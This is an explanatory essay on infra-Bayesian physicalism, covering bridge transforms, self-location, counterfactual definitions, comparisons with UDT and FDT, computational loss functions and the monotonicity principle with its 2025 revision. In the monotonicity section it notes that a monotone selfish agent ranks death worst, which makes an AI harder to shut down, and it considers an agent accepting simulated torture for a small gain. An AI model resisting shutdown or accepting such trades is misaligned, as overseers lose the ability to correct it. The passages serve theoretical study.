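An agent's probabilities are never exact, so a tiny change in them should not completely change its view of which programs run. The bridge transform is continuous when all the sets are finite (Proposition 2.17), so small enough changes in Θ cause only small changes in Br(Θ).

The simpler transform, which only lists possible combinations, doesn't have this property. Suppose a calculator always shows 0 when a program's output is 0, and mistakenly shows 0 with probability ε when the output is 1. As long as ε is above zero, a 0 on the screen is compatible with both outputs, so the simpler transform allows the program to be unrealised with probability 1. When ε is zero, the greatest probability it allows drops to 0. Under the bridge transform, the greatest probability that the program is unrealised is ε.

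Continuity fails if there are infinitely many physical states. Suppose the state is the position of a needle on a scale from 0 to 1. The needle points to 0.5 if a program outputs 0, and to 0.5 + 1/n if it outputs 1. For every n ≥ 2, the two positions are different, so the world certainly runs the program and the greatest probability of "unrealised" is 0. In the limit the positions coincide, and that probability jumps to 1. This can't happen with finitely many states, because the states can't move closer together. Two outputs can become harder to tell apart only if their probability distributions overlap more, and the transform varies continuously with that overlap.

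Physicists usually treat positions and field strengths as continuous, so the exception matters. Kosoy and Appel say a weaker property, Scott continuity, still appears to hold for infinite sets. Roughly, it covers limits that an agent approaches by adding information at every step.

### Conflicting aims and the missing axioms

A transform that also let the agent infer that a program isn't running would be useful. One way to build it would be to keep only the members of Br(Θ) with the largest possible sets α. For the calculator stuck at 0, α would then have to be {0, 1}, and the agent would conclude that the world doesn't run the primality test.

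But if the agent later learns that the number is prime, the support bound requires α to be {1}, a possibility the agent had already excluded. The same happens if it opens the case and finds working circuits. Kosoy and Appel pointed out in 2021 that this change breaks Propositions 2.9 and 2.10, and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. The second version of the transform, from 2025, makes much the same change. It is still idempotent but no longer satisfies Proposition 2.9.

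Nobody has yet produced a list of axioms that only one transform satisfies. Such a list could show that one of the two existing definitions is right, or lead to a better one. The properties in this section are not enough. An operation that always set α to {y}, so that every program ran in every world, would satisfy downward closure, the support bound, idempotence, and all the rules for refinement, mixing, conjunction and continuity. It would fail Proposition 2.6, which requires the greatest probability of "unrealised" to equal the overlap between the two distributions, but that proposition covers only a single program with two possible outputs. A complete list would need a similar requirement for any number of programs, and whoever writes it would have to choose between Proposition 2.9 and the ability to express that a program isn't running.

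## How the agent finds itself and compares policies

The bridge transform works on any program, including the agent's own. An agent that knows its program can therefore look for itself in a description of the world the same way it looks for a primality test.

### Knowing one's own program

Let G be the agent's program, which takes a history h and outputs the next action, G(h). Kosoy explained to Filan that if the universe runs G on a history, the agent exists and has observed that history. Conversely, an agent that has observed a history knows that the true hypothesis describes a universe that runs G on that history.

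A computational universe must therefore include the output of G on every history. With two actions, two observations and a horizon of three actions, there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories. One bit encodes each action, so there are 2²¹, or about two million, computational universes. An agent with eight actions would need three one-bit programs for each history. Each computational universe y specifies a complete policy for the agent, and G_y(h) is the action that y assigns to history h.

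The agent can get hold of G by *quining*. A quine, as Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025) define it in *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, is a deterministic program that prints itself. Such a program can't simply contain a copy of its whole text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Instead, it contains one piece of text that it uses twice, as instructions and as data. Here is an English version:

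Write the next sentence twice, putting quotation marks around the second copy. "Write the next sentence twice, putting quotation marks around the second copy."

Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces both sentences exactly. An agent can use the same trick to construct its own text and then calculate with the text instead of printing it.

Quining requires a finite program, which AIXI doesn't have, and Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to define a physicalist AIXI. People don't know their own programs, but Kosoy argues that a person can still follow the theory by carrying out a procedure that quines its own text. The procedure is then the agent. Kosoy also points out that several programs can fit the same self-referring description and make different choices, so the theory doesn't always give a unique recommendation.

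### Two rooms

Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that may see a red room or a green room, and then lifts its left or right hand. Suppose the world contains a record of the hand that G lifts in the red room, and nothing in the world depends on what G does in the green room. The agent's only decision comes after it sees the room, so it has four possible policies. In the names below, the first letter is the hand for the red room and the second is the hand for the green room.

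| Policy | Red room | Green room | World's record | Largest possible α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | left | left | left | {LL, LR} |
| LR | left | right | left | {LL, LR} |
| RL | right | left | right | {RL, RR} |
| RR | right | right | right | {RL, RR} |

The agent is totally uncertain about its own policy, so its hypothesis is total uncertainty over the four pairs of a policy and the record it produces. As before, the manifest facts α can include only computational universes that fit the physical state. If the record shows "left", those universes are LL and LR.

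LL and LR agree about the red room, as do RL and RR, so in either case the output of G there is realised. Before the agent knows which hand it will lift, it can therefore conclude that it exists in the red room.

LL and LR disagree about the green room, so the largest α doesn't fix the output there. But α can always be smaller, and if it were {LL}, the world would be running G in both rooms, perhaps through some detail that the hypothesis doesn't describe. The hypothesis therefore doesn't determine whether the agent exists in the green room.

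An agent may also find itself only with some probability. Suppose the recorder leaves a blank one time in ten, whichever hand G lifts. The distributions over records for "left" and "right" then overlap by 0.1, so the greatest probability that the agent doesn't exist in the red room is 0.1.

### Supposing a policy

To evaluate a policy π, the agent conjoins its transformed belief with the event that it follows π. Kosoy and Appel consider two definitions of this event.

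The *naive* definition requires G to agree with π on every history. It is the set

C_naive(π) = {(y, α) : y ∈ α, and G_y(h) = π(h) for every history h}.

In the two-room example, supposing LR leaves the pairs (LR, {LL, LR}) and (LR, {LR}). As in Newcomb's problem, this works only because the agent is uncertain about its own behaviour.

The naive definition causes a problem because somebody could run G on a history that never happened. Kosoy describes a copy that wakes up with made-up memories. Under this definition, the agent's policy also determines what the copy does, so the agent has to plan for the possibility that its own memories are false.

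The *fair* definition makes the agent responsible for its action on a history h only if the history meets two conditions:

1. For every earlier point g in h, every computational universe in α assigns to g the action that h records there.
2. Some complete destiny that begins with h is consistent with y. In particular, any answers from the agent's computer that h records must match the outputs in y.

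C_fair(π) contains the pairs (y, α) with y in α for which G_y(h) = π(h) on all such histories. The first condition requires the world to have run G at every earlier step, but it doesn't require the world to run G on h itself.

This condition rules out a copy whose memory has a gap, such as one that remembers three steps when the world ran G on only the first. It also rules out a copy that remembers lifting its right hand in a situation where G would have lifted the left. The second condition concerns the computer on which the agent runs experiments. If the computer reports that a number is prime, the agent is responsible for its next action only in computational universes where the primality test really outputs 1, so it can rely on the answer when choosing that action.

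Filan asked whether sleep or general anaesthesia would break the chain of memories. Kosoy replied that the continuity is logical, not physical. G receives only a sequence of actions and observations, so nothing is missing if the sequence resumes where it left off after the operation.

### The complete decision rule

Let Br(prior) be the agent's combined belief about pairs (y, α), averaged over its hypotheses after the transform. The agent supposes a policy and calculates the worst-case expected loss:

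L_pol(π) = (Br(prior) ∩ ⊤_C_fair(π))(L).

The loss function L assigns a number to each pair (y, α), so it depends only on the outputs of programs and on what the world determines about them. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest L_pol.

For the two rooms, let the first hypothesis be the one above, with a prior probability of 0.75. Under the second hypothesis, which has probability 0.25, the world records only the hand lifted in the green room. Suppose the losses are as follows:

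| | Left hand | Right hand |
|---|---|---|
| World runs G in the red room | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| World runs G in the green room | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If the world runs G in both rooms, the loss is the lower of the two numbers. If it runs G in neither, the loss is 1.

Take LR under the first hypothesis. If α is {LL, LR}, the world runs G only in the red room, and the loss is 0.2. If α is {LR}, the world runs G in both rooms, and the loss is 0.1. The worst case is 0.2. The same calculation for every policy gives:

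| Policy | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | L_pol |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.300 |
| LR | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.175 |
| RL | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.675 |
| RR | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.550 |

The agent chooses LR. The naive definition gives the same numbers, because there are no earlier steps for anyone to falsify.

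The agent never uses Bayes' rule in this calculation, but its observations still work as evidence. Changing the hand for the red room from left to right adds 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 to the loss, all of it from the first hypothesis. The second hypothesis doesn't affect that choice, because its worst case is the same whichever hand G would lift in a red room. On seeing red, the agent therefore acts as if it had ruled out the second hypothesis. Kosoy told Filan that the formalism is updateless in this sense. The agent fixes its whole policy in advance, but only some of its hypotheses affect what the policy does after a given observation.

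A hypothesis under which nothing depends on G has a loss of 1 for every policy, so it adds the same amount to every row and can't change the ranking. The agent can therefore ignore worlds that it doesn't exist in. The number of identical copies of the agent doesn't matter either, because α contains only what the world settles about G's output on a history, not how many times the world runs G.

### Why false memories prevent learning

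The two definitions can disagree once the agent acts more than once. Suppose the agent may see two rooms in a row and lifts a hand in each. It has two hypotheses:

- Under hypothesis A, with probability 0.4, both rooms are red.
- Under hypothesis B, with probability 0.6, the agent sees one green room. Elsewhere, a machine runs G on the history "red room, left hand, red room". Nothing in this world runs G on "red room" alone.

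The loss is 0 if the world runs G in two red rooms and G lifts its left hand in both. It is also 0 if the world runs G in a green room and on the machine's history, and G lifts its right hand on that history. Otherwise the loss is 1.

An agent that remembers two red rooms should conclude that A is true and lift its left hand again, at least if it can trust its memory. The table compares this with lifting the right hand the second time:

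| Hands in the first and second red rooms | Loss under A | Loss under B, naive | Loss under B, fair | Total, naive | Total, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Left, right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The naive agent prefers to lift its right hand in the second room because it thinks it is more likely to be the machine's copy. If A is true, its loss is 1 even though its observations settled the question. Lifting the right hand in the first red room doesn't help, since no policy that does so has a total below 0.4.

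More evidence wouldn't solve the problem. After a hundred red rooms, there could still be a hypothesis under which a machine runs G on the memory of a hundred red rooms. This is why Kosoy and Appel say that no learning guarantee is possible for an agent that is responsible for copies with fake memories.

Under the fair definition, the agent isn't responsible for the machine's copy, because B leaves open what G outputs on "red room". In the worst case, the copy then lifts its left hand whatever the agent's policy. B contributes 0.6 to both rows, so the choice depends only on A, and the agent lifts its left hand.

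If the prior is right, the fair agent's expected loss is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the naive agent, because the fair agent gives up its influence over the copy. The argument for the fair definition therefore depends on how much one values being able to learn. The fair definition also doesn't exclude every deceptive simulation. If the machine first ran G on "red room" and then on the longer history, there would be no gap, and an agent that lifts its left hand in the first room would be responsible for what the copy does next.

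Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative because they have proved only one result that supports it. They show that C_fair(π) doesn't depend on what π does on impossible histories, which are those where the agent remembers an action that π would not have taken. Suppose π lifts the right hand in a red room, but in some history the agent remembers lifting its left hand there. The fair definition requires G to follow π in the red room, so G lifts the right hand. The remembered action then differs from G's, so the first condition excludes the history. The naive definition lacks this property because it requires G to match π on impossible histories too.

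Kosoy and Appel hope that regret bounds will provide better support. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses naive counterfactuals for simplicity. Some of its expected values change under the fair definition, but all its theorems remain true.

### Comparison with updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the first statement of updateless decision theory, begins with an agent in much the same position. It has its own source code S and a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string Y. In a later version, the agent chooses a whole policy, written as a mapping f from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the expected utility of a mapping as

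EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

Here E is one possible way the programs the agent cares about could run, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the mapping f with the highest expected utility before it looks at its input, then applies f to that input.

L_pol has the same structure as Dai's rule, but uses a loss instead of a utility and a worst case instead of an average. The main advance is in M, which Dai left to a "mathematical intuition" that his theory doesn't specify. Kosoy and Appel construct the corresponding belief from the prior, the bridge transform and conjunction, though they still have to choose the prior. Their rule is also less updateless than Dai's, which corresponds to the naive definition.

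As in functional decision theory, a supposed choice sets G's output everywhere G runs, because a computational universe contains only one output for G on each history. If a predictor runs G on the agent's history, supposing a different action also changes the prediction.

One example is the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, under the hypothesis that the predictor fills the second box exactly when G would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. If the loss depends only on the money that G's policy earns, it is about 0.001 when the agent supposes that G leaves the $1,000, and about 0.999 when it supposes that G always takes both boxes. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000, as functional decision theory recommends.

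In the repeated version of this problem, an infra-Bayesian agent could fail because it might never see evidence against a false prediction. The physicalist agent avoids this failure here only because its hypothesis already connects the box to G's output. This does not show that the agent could learn such a hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel list the relationship between pseudocausality and the fair definition as a question for future work.

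The fair agent can depart from functional decision theory when a predictor skips part of a history. In counterfactual mugging, suppose the predictor asks for the $100 immediately after the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the predictor runs G on the agent's actual history followed by "heads". The agent went through every step before the coin flip, so it is responsible for the copy's answer and pays the $100.

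Now suppose the request would come a day after the toss, when the agent has also chosen its breakfast. On tails, the predictor simulates only the agent's answer to the request, so nothing runs G on the breakfast choice that would have followed heads. If heads and tails are two equally likely hypotheses in the prior, the fair agent treats the simulated answer as outside its control. With the earlier losses of 1 for paying and 0.990 for breaking even, its worst-case expected loss is 0.995 if it pays and 0.990 if it refuses, so it refuses. Functional decision theory would still recommend paying. If the coin toss is instead a probability inside a single hypothesis, the agent still pays, because no member of that belief can give full weight to both a G that pays on heads and a G that refuses on tails.

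Some philosophers reject the standard that all these theories share, arguing that a policy's success doesn't show that each choice it recommends is rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. The objection applies equally to L_pol, which evaluates choices only as parts of policies.

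Another objection, from within the updateless tradition, is that an updateless agent goes on caring about outcomes its observations have ruled out, which can stop it from ever acting on what it has learned. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers an agent with $500 that faces five counterfactual muggings. Each time it agrees to pay, it loses $100 in one branch and gains $10,000 in the other. An updateless agent that maximises its average wealth agrees all five times and ends up with nothing in the unlucky branch. The essay considers a compromise in which the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches. It then agrees only twice, and ends up with $20,500 in one branch and $300 in the other. *Geometric UDT* develops this idea into a general rule. Each hypothesis has a fallback, the result of simply updating on observations, and the agent chooses the policy that maximises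 the product of the hypotheses' gains over their fallbacks.

In a December 2025 comment on the first essay, Kosoy agreed that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn. Kosoy proposes separating uncertainty about physics from uncertainty about logic. The agent should plan from its prior about physics but learn about logic from experience. Kosoy expects a no-regret condition for Formal Computational Realism to provide something like the learning the essay asks for, but hasn't proved this.

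## What the agent can value, and the dispute over monotonicity

The loss function L(y, α) doesn't include physical states, so an agent can value paperclips or people only if it can describe them as computations. Kosoy and Appel accepted this restriction to solve a problem that arises when an agent changes its mind about physics.

### Ontological crises

Suppose a programmer builds an agent that believes in classical physics and gives it the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. Classical physics defines temperature by the movement of atoms, so the goal is easy to state. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new model may not include atoms. The agent would then have no way to score a state of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*.

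An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal concerns only its own observations, which keep the same form whatever physics it believes in. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. Kosoy made a related complaint to Filan that people care about someone else's suffering even if they never see it.

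De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal into the new model. In one example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program searches for a map from the five positions to the four under which moving and looking have nearly the same results in both models. The best map from ten runs matches the two ends and sends the middle position to each of the old inner positions with probability about one half. The agent's translated goal is still to stand at the right end.

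De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also matches the models by the agent's actions and observations, so it depends on the Cartesian boundary that Kosoy and Appel want to remove.

Kosoy and Appel object to any map from physical states to the things an agent values, because such a map is another bridge rule. Each hypothesis would need its own map, and the bits that describe it would bring back the earlier problems. Simulators trying to deceive the agent could build a universe in which the map has an unusually short description. And once a hypothesis defines a paperclip, it takes only a few more bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red.

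### Losses for computations

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent values the computations that physical processes carry out, not the processes themselves. Because all hypotheses share Γ, the loss function keeps its meaning when the agent replaces one theory of physics with another. It also doesn't depend on the agent's sensors or motors, so two agents with different bodies can have the same loss function. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* counts this as an advantage for defining when an AI shares a person's values.

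The simplest case is a selfish agent, which cares only about its own life and starts with an ordinary loss L(d) for each destiny d. Kosoy and Appel first collect the agent's *experienced histories*. Such a history ha consists of a history h for which the agent is responsible under the fair definition, followed by an action a that every computational universe in α gives as the output of the agent's program G on h. If X(y, α) is the set of experienced histories, the selfish loss is

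L_phys(y, α) = min over ha in X(y, α) of [ max over destinies d that begin with ha of L(d) ].

The maximum assumes the worst about everything the world leaves unsettled after a history, and the minimum then picks the best history.

For example, suppose an agent rests or works, sees sun or rain, and then rests or works again. Resting twice has a loss of 0.1 in the sun and 0.4 in the rain. The worst destiny that begins with rest has a loss of 0.8. If the agent's program always rests, the formula gives these losses:

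| Where the world runs G | Interpretation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the start and after sun | One copy with a full life | 0.1 |
| At the start only | The agent dies after its first action | 0.8 |
| At the start, after sun and after rain | Two copies with different lives | 0.1 |
| Nowhere | The agent never exists | 1 |

An agent that dies early gets the loss of the worst life it could still have had. If there are several copies, the best-off copy determines the loss. If the agent never exists, there is no history to choose from, so the loss is the highest possible.

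This loss function refers to the agent's own program. The loss function of an agent that wants Alice to be happy would refer to Alice's program instead, and the agent would have the same goal whatever its own program was. Kosoy told Filan that an agent could also care about a program that represents a whole society, including the interactions between its members.

The agent may also care about something it can't observe, such as what happens in a locked room. Kosoy and Appel describe the hidden state with a transition program, which computes the next state from the current state, the agent's action and whatever else affects the room. A history then counts only if the world runs both the agent's program and the transition program along it.

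### Gliders and diamonds

The same idea works for an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. A cell's state after one step depends on 9 cells, and its state after t steps depends on (2t + 1)² cells. Let Tₜ be the program that computes the cell's state after t steps from the initial states of those (2t + 1)² cells.

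The agent considers finite pieces of a grid's history. A piece consists of a set C of cells at particular times, and an assignment h of a state to each of them. It is admissible if it meets two conditions:

1. If C includes a cell at some time, it also includes all the earlier cells on which that cell's state depends.
2. Every computational universe in α gives the states in h as the outputs of the programs Tₜ.

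The loss is again a minimum of a maximum. For each admissible piece, the agent finds the highest loss among the complete histories that agree with it, then chooses the piece for which this loss is lowest.

Suppose the agent's loss is 0 if there is a glider at step 1,000 and 1 otherwise. If a computer somewhere simulates a lone glider for 1,000 steps, the piece that covers the glider and its past is admissible. Every complete history that contains this piece has a glider at step 1,000, so the loss is 0. If the computer stops at step 600 and nothing else in the world continues the calculation, the worst complete history has no glider at step 1,000, so the loss is 1.

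Even if an agent wants as many gliders as possible, this loss function can't reward it for simulating the same glider again. As with copies of the agent, only the variety of computations matters. This is because the second condition depends on the pattern of cells but not on its position, so if one run with a glider is admissible, so is a history with a thousand copies of that run far apart on the infinite grid.

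For a diamond maximiser, the designer first chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as classical physics, where diamond is defined by its hardness and chemistry, or nonrelativistic quantum mechanics, where it is defined by its molecular structure. These definitions may pick out the same objects in our universe but different ones in another, and Kosoy and Appel don't think either is uniquely correct. The agent then treats the theory like the rules of the Game of Life and wants the world to run simulations of histories that contain a lot of diamond. Kosoy and Appel left open what to do if the theory is itself probabilistic.

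They think human values are much like a diamond maximiser's. People mostly value things that involve other people, and our brains may contain an implicit "theory of people" that defines these things.

This approach makes the ontological crisis less severe but doesn't remove it. When the diamond maximiser adopts a new theory of physics, its loss function still has a definite value for every pair (y, α). But its goal is useful only if the new theory implies that real diamonds run the computations of the old theory, and Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that a hypothesis may not imply this. A classical theory of matter is only approximately true, so the world may determine some of its outputs but not others. The agent has to learn how the two theories are connected, although its designer no longer has to translate between them.

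### A thing and its simulation

Because the loss function ignores physical states, the agent can't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. A sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a universe full of paperclips would satisfy a physicalist paperclip maximiser.

Filan asked whether an agent could want chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy answered that in some sense it can't. Filan then compared a quantum world containing a computer that simulates a classical world with a classical world containing a computer that simulates a quantum one. Both worlds run the classical and the quantum computations, so the agent's loss is the same in both if the manifest facts are otherwise the same.

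Kosoy concedes that one could find this objectionable, but also finds it liberating. If physicists discovered that quarks were made of strings, or that our world was a simulation, most people would still care just as much about trees and their friends. So would a computationalist agent, but an agent that valued a particular kind of physical matter might conclude that nothing it cared about had ever existed.

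However, some people care about more than the computation. Someone might want to climb an actual mountain, not just have every experience of climbing one. The framework can represent this wish only if the mountain involves computations that the simulated experience leaves out. A complete simulation of the mountain would include those computations too, so the framework can't represent a preference for the actual mountain over a complete simulation.

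### The monotonicity principle

In the 2021 version of the framework, the agent also can't act on a preference for a program not to run. This restriction is less deliberate, and Kosoy described it to Filan as the version's weirdest and most controversial feature. It arises because downward closure means that any program may be running, and the agent plans for the worst case.

Suppose the agent's loss is 0.9 if a program runs and 0.2 if it doesn't, whatever the program outputs. If the agent runs the program, its loss is 0.9. The worst-case loss is the same if the agent doesn't run it, because the program could be running somewhere anyway, so the agent has no reason to refrain.

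In general, the agent behaves as though its loss function were

L_max(y, α) = max over α′ of L(y, α′),

where α′ ranges over the subsets of α that contain y. Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 3.1 states that L and L_max always have the same worst-case expected value. L_max can never fall when α gets larger, because a larger α has more subsets. The agent might as well start with a loss function that has this property. This is the *monotonicity principle*, the requirement that the agent's loss never rise because the world settles more about computations.

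Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. If we ignore possible links between the two computations, its loss must satisfy four inequalities:

- L(neither) ≥ L(red only)
- L(neither) ≥ L(green only)
- L(red only) ≥ L(both)
- L(green only) ≥ L(both)

Having neither experience must be the worst case, and having both must be the best. The agent may prefer either room to the other.

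Now suppose the green room is a torture chamber, and the designer writes a loss function that reflects this:

| Experiences | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Green only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The designer wanted the agent to prefer nonexistence to torture, but the agent is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent to adding torture to a life that already includes the red room, even though the designer assigned this a large penalty. The agent still prefers the red room to nothing, so the monotonicity principle removes only the preferences against running a computation.

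For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse, however miserable the copy is. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish AI to accept being shut down. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it values. Adding a separate world can never do harm, so no world can be worse than nothing. Many people disagree because they can imagine lives and worlds that are better not created.

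### How much harm the principle could do

Kosoy and Appel considered an AI that learns a person's loss function and acts on its monotone version. They thought the outcome would usually be close to the best one for that person. The AI would choose wrongly if its only options were to destroy everything or to create something even worse, but they argued that something must already have gone badly wrong before it faced that choice. The AI could also go wrong by creating several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible.

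Kosoy and Appel saw little incentive to create such worlds, with one exception. An AI compromising between several people might give each of them a separate world. If Alice's ideal world includes things that Bob considers atrocities, the AI wouldn't count these against the plan on Bob's behalf. Kosoy and Appel said they might have overlooked other failures.

Limited computing resources give a monotone agent some reason not to simulate suffering, because it could use them to simulate something better. But suffering could also be a by-product of a useful calculation and take little extra computation. The agent would accept any amount of such suffering in exchange for a slightly better result elsewhere.

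A worst-case agent can have the same problem without the bridge transform. Suppose someone offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years. The agent doesn't know what happens inside quarks, and in the worst case they already contain countless copies of this torture. If each further copy of an experience matters less than the last, one more adds almost nothing to the harm. The worst case contains no hidden ice creams, because those would be good, so the child's ice cream counts in full and the agent accepts the offer.

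This argument assumes that the agent's beliefs leave the contents of quarks completely open. An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent could also have a hypothesis that excludes hidden torture, which would give it a reason to refuse. The 2021 bridge transform rules out such a hypothesis, because downward closure puts the hidden computations back into every hypothesis. Counting every copy in full would also block the argument, but Kosoy rejects this on the grounds that the number of copies isn't well defined.

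### Four responses from 2021

Kosoy and Appel suggested four ways to understand the principle, listed roughly from most to least plausible. The first was that perfect physicalists must obey it, but humans are not perfect physicalists. There was no evolutionary need for us to think of ourselves as computations, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. A theory of human values might then need to describe Cartesian agents that live in a physicalist universe, with an extra rule to predict which of several copies a person will experience being. This view explains why people's preferences violate the principle, but an AI built to obey it would still disregard those preferences.

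They also thought the formalism might simply be wrong, but the repair they mentioned, keeping only the largest sets α, conflicts with refinement.

A third possibility was that people who prefer death to some kinds of life don't fully believe in death. An agent that has never died can't be certain what follows, so a reasonable prior gives some weight to an afterlife. Death then has a lower expected loss than the worst case, and an agent that obeys the monotonicity principle might still prefer death to a terrible life. This reinterpretation preserves the mathematics, but it attributes a belief in an afterlife to people who would deny having one.

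The last option was to accept the principle and all its odd consequences.

In the discussion of the post, Kosoy added two more ideas. The first is that the universe may have room for only finitely many computations, in which case running a worthless one is bad because it displaces a valuable one. The second is that we may be confused about whether hell is worse than death. If only the best-off future copy of a person matters, and a "dead copy" always exists, the person's experience might continue in the dead copy instead of the one in hell. About a year after the post, Kosoy still considered the monotonicity principle the strongest objection to the framework, and said that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange.

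### The 2025 revision

In 2025, Marcus Ogren presented a version of the framework without the principle in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, using mathematics that Kosoy had developed. It begins by defining what an agent may believe about computations, without mentioning physical states. A *computationalist hypothesis* is an ultracontribution Θ on pairs (y, α) that satisfies two conditions:

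1. Θ gives weight only to pairs in which y is in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, χ_{y∈α} · (s × id)₊Θ is a subset of Θ.

The second condition is the test from the original bridge transform, with α in place of the physical state. If the hypothesis allows a world that leaves several outputs possible, it must allow each of those outputs. Suppose there are three computational universes. If Θ allows universe 1 with α = {1, 2, 3}, it must also allow universes 2 and 3 with the same α. But it may allow only universe 1 with α = {1}, because the world then determines which universe is true. An agent therefore can't be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the world computes it.

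The condition also affects programs that control other programs. Suppose a machine runs program Q exactly when program P outputs 1. If the world ran Q without determining P's output, a function s could change that output to 0 without changing α. The hypothesis would then have to allow Q to run when P outputs 0, which contradicts the description of the machine. So a world that runs Q must also run P. If P has more than two possible outputs, the world may run it only partly, because running Q requires determining only whether P's output is 1.

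Every belief that the 2021 framework produces meets these conditions. But the conditions don't require downward closure in α, so a computationalist hypothesis can also imply that some program isn't running. Mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are computationalist hypotheses too. Ogren regards this as weak evidence that the concept is natural.

### The conservative bridge transform

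The agent still needs a way to get from physics to a computationalist hypothesis. Ogren calls the 2021 operation the *liberal* bridge transform and uses the *information order* to build a *conservative* one from it. In this order, a triple (y, α, x) is below (y, α′, x) if α is a subset of α′. One contribution is below another if moving its weight to larger sets α, and possibly adding weight, produces the other. In the contributions at the top of the order, the world determines as little as possible.

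The conservative bridge transform of a belief Ξ about programs and physics has four steps:

1. Apply the liberal bridge transform to Ξ.
2. Keep only the maximal members, meaning those with no other member above them in the information order.
3. Apply every function s from Γ to Γ to these members, delete any weight that ends up outside α, and collect all the results.
4. Add all mixtures and limits of these results, along with every smaller contribution.

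The second step removes computations that the physical description gives no reason to include. The third is needed because the maximal members alone might not satisfy the second condition for a computationalist hypothesis. The fourth ensures that the result is an ultracontribution.

The two transforms lead to different conclusions about the earlier examples, in which the agent is totally uncertain about a program's output:

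| Physical world | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Working calculator | The program runs | The program runs |
| Calculator stuck at 0 | The program may or may not run | The program doesn't run |
| Lamp that is off with probability 0.8 or 0.5, depending on the output | The program runs with probability at least 0.3 | The program runs with probability exactly 0.3 |

Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis once the agent drops the physical state, and that every computationalist hypothesis arises this way from some belief about programs and physics. The agent can therefore have any loss function on pairs (y, α). A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the best-off copy, and could try to protect the worst-off. But some of the framework's proofs about quantum mechanics rely on monotonicity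 and would need new versions.

### What the revision gives up

Ogren gives a small example in which the new transform violates the rule for refinement. There are two computational universes, Γ = {1, 2}, and a single physical state ϕ. An agent that knows nothing has a belief ⊤ that allows both (1, ϕ) and (2, ϕ). An agent that knows universe 1 is the true one has a narrower belief Ξ that allows only (1, ϕ).

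| Belief | Pairs (y, α) under the liberal transform | Pairs (y, α) under the conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤, no knowledge | (1, {1}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| Ξ, universe 1 is true | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

When the agent learns more, it keeps one of the possibilities it already had under the liberal transform, but ends up with (1, {1}), which it had excluded, under the conservative transform. Under the liberal transform, ignorance allows any connection between computations and physics, while under the conservative transform it amounts to confidence that there is no connection.

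This example is less troubling than it looks, because an agent that has learned which universe is true is itself part of the physical world, so the physical world now determines a fact that it may not have determined before. The calculator stuck at 0 is a harder case, because an agent that opens the calculator and finds working circuits learns that its earlier certainty was mistaken.

Suppose the agent loses 0.9 if the program runs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Before it opens the calculator, the conservative transform gives a worst-case loss of 0.2, but the true loss is 0.9. The liberal transform gives 0.9 throughout. Kosoy's main argument for planning for the worst case was that the true loss can't exceed the loss the agent calculates. With the conservative transform, this holds only if the physical description includes every relevant detail.

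Kosoy wrote, when proposing the new version, that the monotonicity principle still reflects a real limit on learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one isn't. So the revision changes what the agent can believe and want, but gives it no new way to find out whether a hidden program is running.

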